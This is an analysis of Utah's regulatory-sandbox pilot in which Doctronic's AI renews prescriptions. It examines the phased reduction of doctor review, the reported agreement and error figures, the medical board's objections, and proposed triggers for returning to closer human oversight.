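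| Approval of every case | It takes effect only if a clinician agrees | How often clinicians object, and why | Errors that the clinicians also miss |
| Review afterwards | It takes effect at once, and a clinician checks it later | What happens when nobody steps in first | Harm that appears after the review |
| Sampling | It takes effect at once, and clinicians check a small share | Large changes in the error rate | Rare errors and slow declines |

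Silent running, in which clinicians don't see the AI's answers, puts no patient at risk and keeps the clinicians' decisions independent of the AI's. Penda Health used this approach for the comparison group in its Nairobi clinics. Silent running is harder with a chatbot that interviews patients than with software that reads X-rays, which can process films in the background. A silent trial of a chatbot would need patients to complete the interview and then have a clinician decide without seeing the AI's conclusion.

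When clinicians review every case, they catch some errors before patients are affected, but they can also make the AI look better than it is. Suppose an AI wrongly approves 20 of every 1,000 prescriptions, and reviewers accept 60% of its wrong answers. They object to only eight, so the AI's error rate appears to be 0.8% when it is 2%. If the AI then acts without review, the number of wrong prescriptions that reach patients rises from 12 to 20. Planting known errors among the cases, or asking reviewers to decide some cases before they see the AI's answer, would expose the problem.

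Reviewing a system's decisions afterwards is reasonably safe only if there is still time to undo a mistake. A doctor who checks a prescription the next morning can phone the patient, but one who checks it a month later may find that the patient has taken the wrong drug for 30 days.

Checking a random sample takes little work but misses many errors. If an AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and 1% are wrong, a doctor who checks a random 5% will find no errors in about 60% of months.

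Someone has to decide how good the results must be for a system to move to the next stage, preferably before anyone has seen them. NHS England set no numerical threshold for DERM's move to autonomous use. Utah's ongoing experiment is more closely documented but has a similar gap.

### What Utah and Doctronic agreed

Doctronic is an American company whose chatbot gives medical information. In Utah, the chatbot can also renew prescriptions, for $4 each. The state allows this through a "regulatory sandbox", a programme that suspends certain rules so that companies can test new technology. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes the arrangement with Doctronic as the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI legally take part in renewal decisions. Utah announced it in January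 2026, but the renewals had begun in December, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2026).

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national pharmacy database. The patient then answers questions about why they take the drug, whether it is working, side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, the software sends a 30-, 60- or 90-day prescription to the pharmacy; otherwise, it passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

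The agreement reduces human review in three phases:

- **Phase One:** doctors review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy.
- **Phase Two:** doctors review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients afterwards.
- **Phase Three:** doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month.

Doctronic's proposal includes no silent stage. It cites a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which the company's AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. But diagnosing a new patient is a different task from deciding whether an existing prescription still suits someone.

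Accounts differ on how much review by doctors Phase One required. Fortune (2026) and Medical Economics (2026) reported that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. The signed agreement requires review for 250 patients in total, and *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, gives the same figure. The signed text bound Doctronic, because only a written amendment can change it. The company may have planned to follow the stricter per-class version, but the agreement didn't require it to.

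Reaching 250 doesn't guarantee a move to Phase Two either. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), a letter to the state's medical board, says that Phase One must first demonstrate "consistent safety", but doesn't define that term.

The agreement sets no pass mark for any of its benchmarks. In Phase One, Doctronic reports how many renewals the AI approves, how often doctors agree with it and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. Phase Two adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor, and Phase Three adds patient satisfaction and speed. None of these measures is a health outcome. Doctronic also has to report any harm it becomes aware of, but a patient who has a stroke after an unsuitable renewal may never tell the company.

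### Results from the first nine months

From January to September 2026, Doctronic received 2,317 prescription renewal requests, and its AI completed fewer than 600 of them. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), Doctronic reported these figures to the state, the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained them, and the radio station KUER published them on October 22.

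The AI therefore completed at most about a quarter of the requests. Yet Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that it recommended renewal in 72% of cases in the first five months. The two figures may measure different things, because some patients could have given up early or asked for a drug that wasn't on the list. It is hard to say how much work the AI saves without knowing what happened to the other 1,700 or so requests.

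In the five-month results for Doctronic's AI, the first doctor to review a recommended renewal agreed with the AI in 91% of cases. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second doctor then reviewed those cases. Doctronic says its AI agrees with doctors 97% of the time, but that figure includes every renewal that at least one of the two doctors considered appropriate.

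This method gives the AI's decision a second review only when a doctor objects, which can only raise the approval rate. Suppose two doctors each object to a random 9% of renewals. Then 99.2% of renewals would be approved by at least one doctor, but only 82.8% by both.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, gives a fairer comparison, reporting that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That suggests the AI's recommendations are within the normal range of medical opinion, although agreement can't show whether the AI and the doctors make the same mistakes.

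In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI over safety. The AI completed fewer than 600 of the reviewed renewals, so if all 13 were among those, they made up more than 2%. Even with 600 completed renewals, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 4%.

The severity of those disagreements matters as much as their number. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that no disagreement reported so far carried more than "minor-to-moderate" risk, and that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers had found weaknesses when they tried to trick the system, but the Office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

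The lack of serious incidents is evidence that the AI and its reviewers are safe together, but much weaker evidence that the AI is safe alone, because a doctor had to approve each renewal before the pharmacy received it. The doctors who produced the five-month results worked for Doctronic. The state has since begun its own review with ten volunteer clinicians.

Doctors also considered the AI too cautious in 31% of the cases it passed to them. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. The state is right not to rush this, because a less cautious AI would decide cases that the current one leaves to doctors, and the Phase One results wouldn't show how well it handles them.

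The pilot was still in Phase One seven months after it began, and Nonalgorithmic's November account doesn't report a move to Phase Two. The AI has therefore been advisory so far, although early headlines described it as prescribing without a doctor.

### How much the three phases could reveal

Even if doctors found no errors in 250 independent cases, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2% by the rule of three. In a service that issued 100,000 renewals a year, that would be 1,200 errors a year.

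Those 250 patients also have to cover about 190 drugs, which is fewer than two patients per drug on average. Most would probably take common medicines, such as blood pressure pills, so Phase One could end without a single patient on some of the riskier drugs. The version reported in the press, with 250 reviews in each drug class, would have been a much better test. The agreement lists at least nine classes, so that version would have required at least 2,250 reviews. Even if the reviews found no errors, the true error rate within any one class could still be 1.2%.

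If doctors also found no errors among the 1,000 patients in Phase Two, the highest plausible error rate across both phases would fall to 0.24%. But Fierce Healthcare describes Phase Two as a check of only 10% of cases. If doctors found no errors in those 100 checks, Phase Two alone could rule out only error rates above 3%, compared with 0.3% for the 1,000 checks under the signed terms.

The pilot may also be too small for its own plan. It completed fewer than 600 renewals in nine months, or fewer than 67 a month. At that pace, Phase Two would take at least 15 months, and longer if some patients renew several drugs, but the whole agreement lasts 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more. In Phase Three, doctors would check only three to seven renewals a month, so they could easily go a year without seeing an error that affects one patient in 100.

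### What the AI and its reviewers can't see

More reviews wouldn't catch every error, because the doctors judged the renewals from the information the AI had gathered. If that information didn't show that a patient's kidneys were failing, the doctor might not know.

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), a pharmacy record may not include blood tests, blood pressure readings or a recent pregnancy. It may also list a prescription as active after a hospital doctor has stopped it. The AI asks patients about changes in their health and whether they have had the right tests, but patients may have forgotten the results or never known them.

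Jaiswal, Gorijavolu, Hernandez-Boussard and Celi made this a central criticism in *When an Algorithm Renews a Prescription* (JAMA Internal Medicine, August 2026). They note that the public documents don't show that the system can access laboratory results or doctors' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they write, in a passage that Nonalgorithmic quotes.

The drug list attached to the agreement includes levothyroxine, for thyroid disease, and sacubitril-valsartan, for heart failure, which both require blood tests for safe use. The Office had argued in its May memo that the list excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, but the same memo recommends blood tests for several other drugs on the list.

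The Office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's medical record or give the patient a free telehealth appointment. It decided to require only that the company recommend these options and record why patients decline them. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and a strict rule could exclude some of the people who most need an easier way to renew a prescription.

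The memo also argues that many ordinary renewals are made with no better information. A doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests with little review, and a Utah pharmacist can give an emergency refill without consulting the prescriber. These are sensible comparators for a patient whose medicine would otherwise run out, but poor ones for a patient whose own doctor would have checked the latest blood test. The memo accepts that past results matter most in chronic disease, the focus of the pilot. It gives no error rate for ordinary renewals, so nobody can use it to judge whether the AI matches human performance.

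Its most useful proposal is to give different drugs different degrees of autonomy:

| Drug | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Flecainide, for irregular heartbeat | Remove it from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which reduce clotting | Ask about bleeding, interacting drugs and planned procedures before each refill, and send any "yes" to a doctor; require current laboratory results and regular visits |
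| Prednisone, a steroid, when taken long term | Require a doctor's visit at day 60 and every three months afterwards |
| Chlorthalidone, for high blood pressure | Require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a doctor's visit at day 90 |

These rules would protect patients from known dangers without waiting for a rare error to appear in a sample. They also show how much the first version of the list left to the AI. A later presentation by the state reports that one drug has come off the list and the process for certain others is clearer.

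### The dispute with the medical board

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They said they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Without this reassessment, a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for years.

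The state refused the next day. It argued mainly that the pilot was already operating safely because a doctor was reviewing every renewal. It also said that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, that the AI must pass complex cases to a doctor, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it didn't meet its safety benchmarks. It invited the board to examine the data.

That is a good answer to the demand for an immediate suspension if the reviewers catch most of the AI's errors. But it doesn't answer the board's objection to letting the AI renew prescriptions alone, because the safeguard the state relied on ends after Phase One. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon, and that none of the five people overseeing the programme was a doctor. The state has since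 set up a joint working group with the board.

The American College of Physicians later urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without clear, independently validated evidence that they are safe and effective. Requiring this evidence is better than suspending the pilot, because reviewing every renewal produces some of it and the pilot can continue while outside clinicians collect the rest.

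Jaiswal and colleagues also ask who is responsible for a mistake. When a doctor wrongly renews a drug, the patient can identify a clinician, a licence and an insurer. With automated renewal, responsibility could fall on the developer, a doctor who reviewed earlier cases, the state, the pharmacy or even the patient who accepted the terms. According to the article, those terms disclaim a doctor–patient relationship and limit damages. In May, the state had proposed removing such clauses from the renewal service's terms, including a cap of $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The state's presentation lists updated terms among the improvements, so the article may describe an older version. Doctronic carries malpractice insurance, and the agreement preserves patients' legal remedies.

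### The pilots of October 2026

Utah expanded the experiment in October. The new pilots cover prescription renewals, acne and physical therapy after childbirth, and have outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). They could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review, according to Vaidya (2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). Two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined the state's programme (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

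Outside evaluation is clearly better than relying on a company's own doctors. The Doctronic pilot began with no plans for an independent evaluation, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Even an independent evaluator needs a pass mark, enough patients and a way to find errors that reviewers miss.

The acne pilot goes further than Doctronic's because the AI can issue a patient's first prescription. Doctors must still review every case, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026). Good results with renewals are no reason to shorten the review of first prescriptions, because with a renewal, a clinician has already made the diagnosis and chosen the treatment.

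### When to return to closer review

The Doctronic agreement describes how the AI can gain autonomy, but nothing in it automatically returns the pilot to an earlier phase. Either side can end the agreement at any time, and the state can demand a plan if the company breaks its obligations. The state says it can also intervene if Doctronic misses its safety benchmarks, but these have no numbers attached, so it would be hard to tell clearly whether the company had missed one.

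A renewal service could agree on triggers like these before it goes live:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| A renewal seriously harms a patient, or nearly does | Doctors approve every renewal of that drug until investigators find the cause |
| Reviewers find seven errors among 300 randomly chosen renewals | Doctors approve every renewal |
| The maker changes the model, its questions or its thresholds | The new version runs silently, then needs approval for every case |
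| The state adds a drug to the list | Doctors approve every renewal of that drug |
| The AI's approval rate jumps for no known reason | Doctors review all recent approvals |
| The pharmacy database is unavailable | Each request goes to a doctor |
| Reviewers fall behind with their checks | The AI stops renewing prescriptions alone until they catch up |

The threshold of seven errors assumes the state would tolerate an error rate of 1%. At that rate, a sample of 300 would contain seven or more errors only about 3% of the time, so false alarms would be rare. If the error rate rose to 3%, the sample would reach the threshold about 80% of the time. A state that wanted to detect a smaller rise as reliably would need a larger sample.

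At the Doctronic pilot's current pace, it would take almost four years to collect a sample of 300 by checking 10% of renewals. A service that small should keep reviewing every case. At two or three minutes each, the reviews would take a doctor only a few minutes a day.

Changes to the product need their own trigger for review because they can look minor. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes significant changes after approval with less scrutiny than the original product received. Doctronic already hopes to add injectable drugs to its list once it has shown the system is safe.

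Returning to closer review also requires enough doctors. If a service issues 10,000 renewals a month and checks 5% of them, doctors review 500. If a trigger sends every case back to a doctor, that number rises to 10,000, and some patients could run out of medicine while they wait. Before the AI acts alone, the company should have to show which doctors would take over, how quickly they could start and which patients they would see first.
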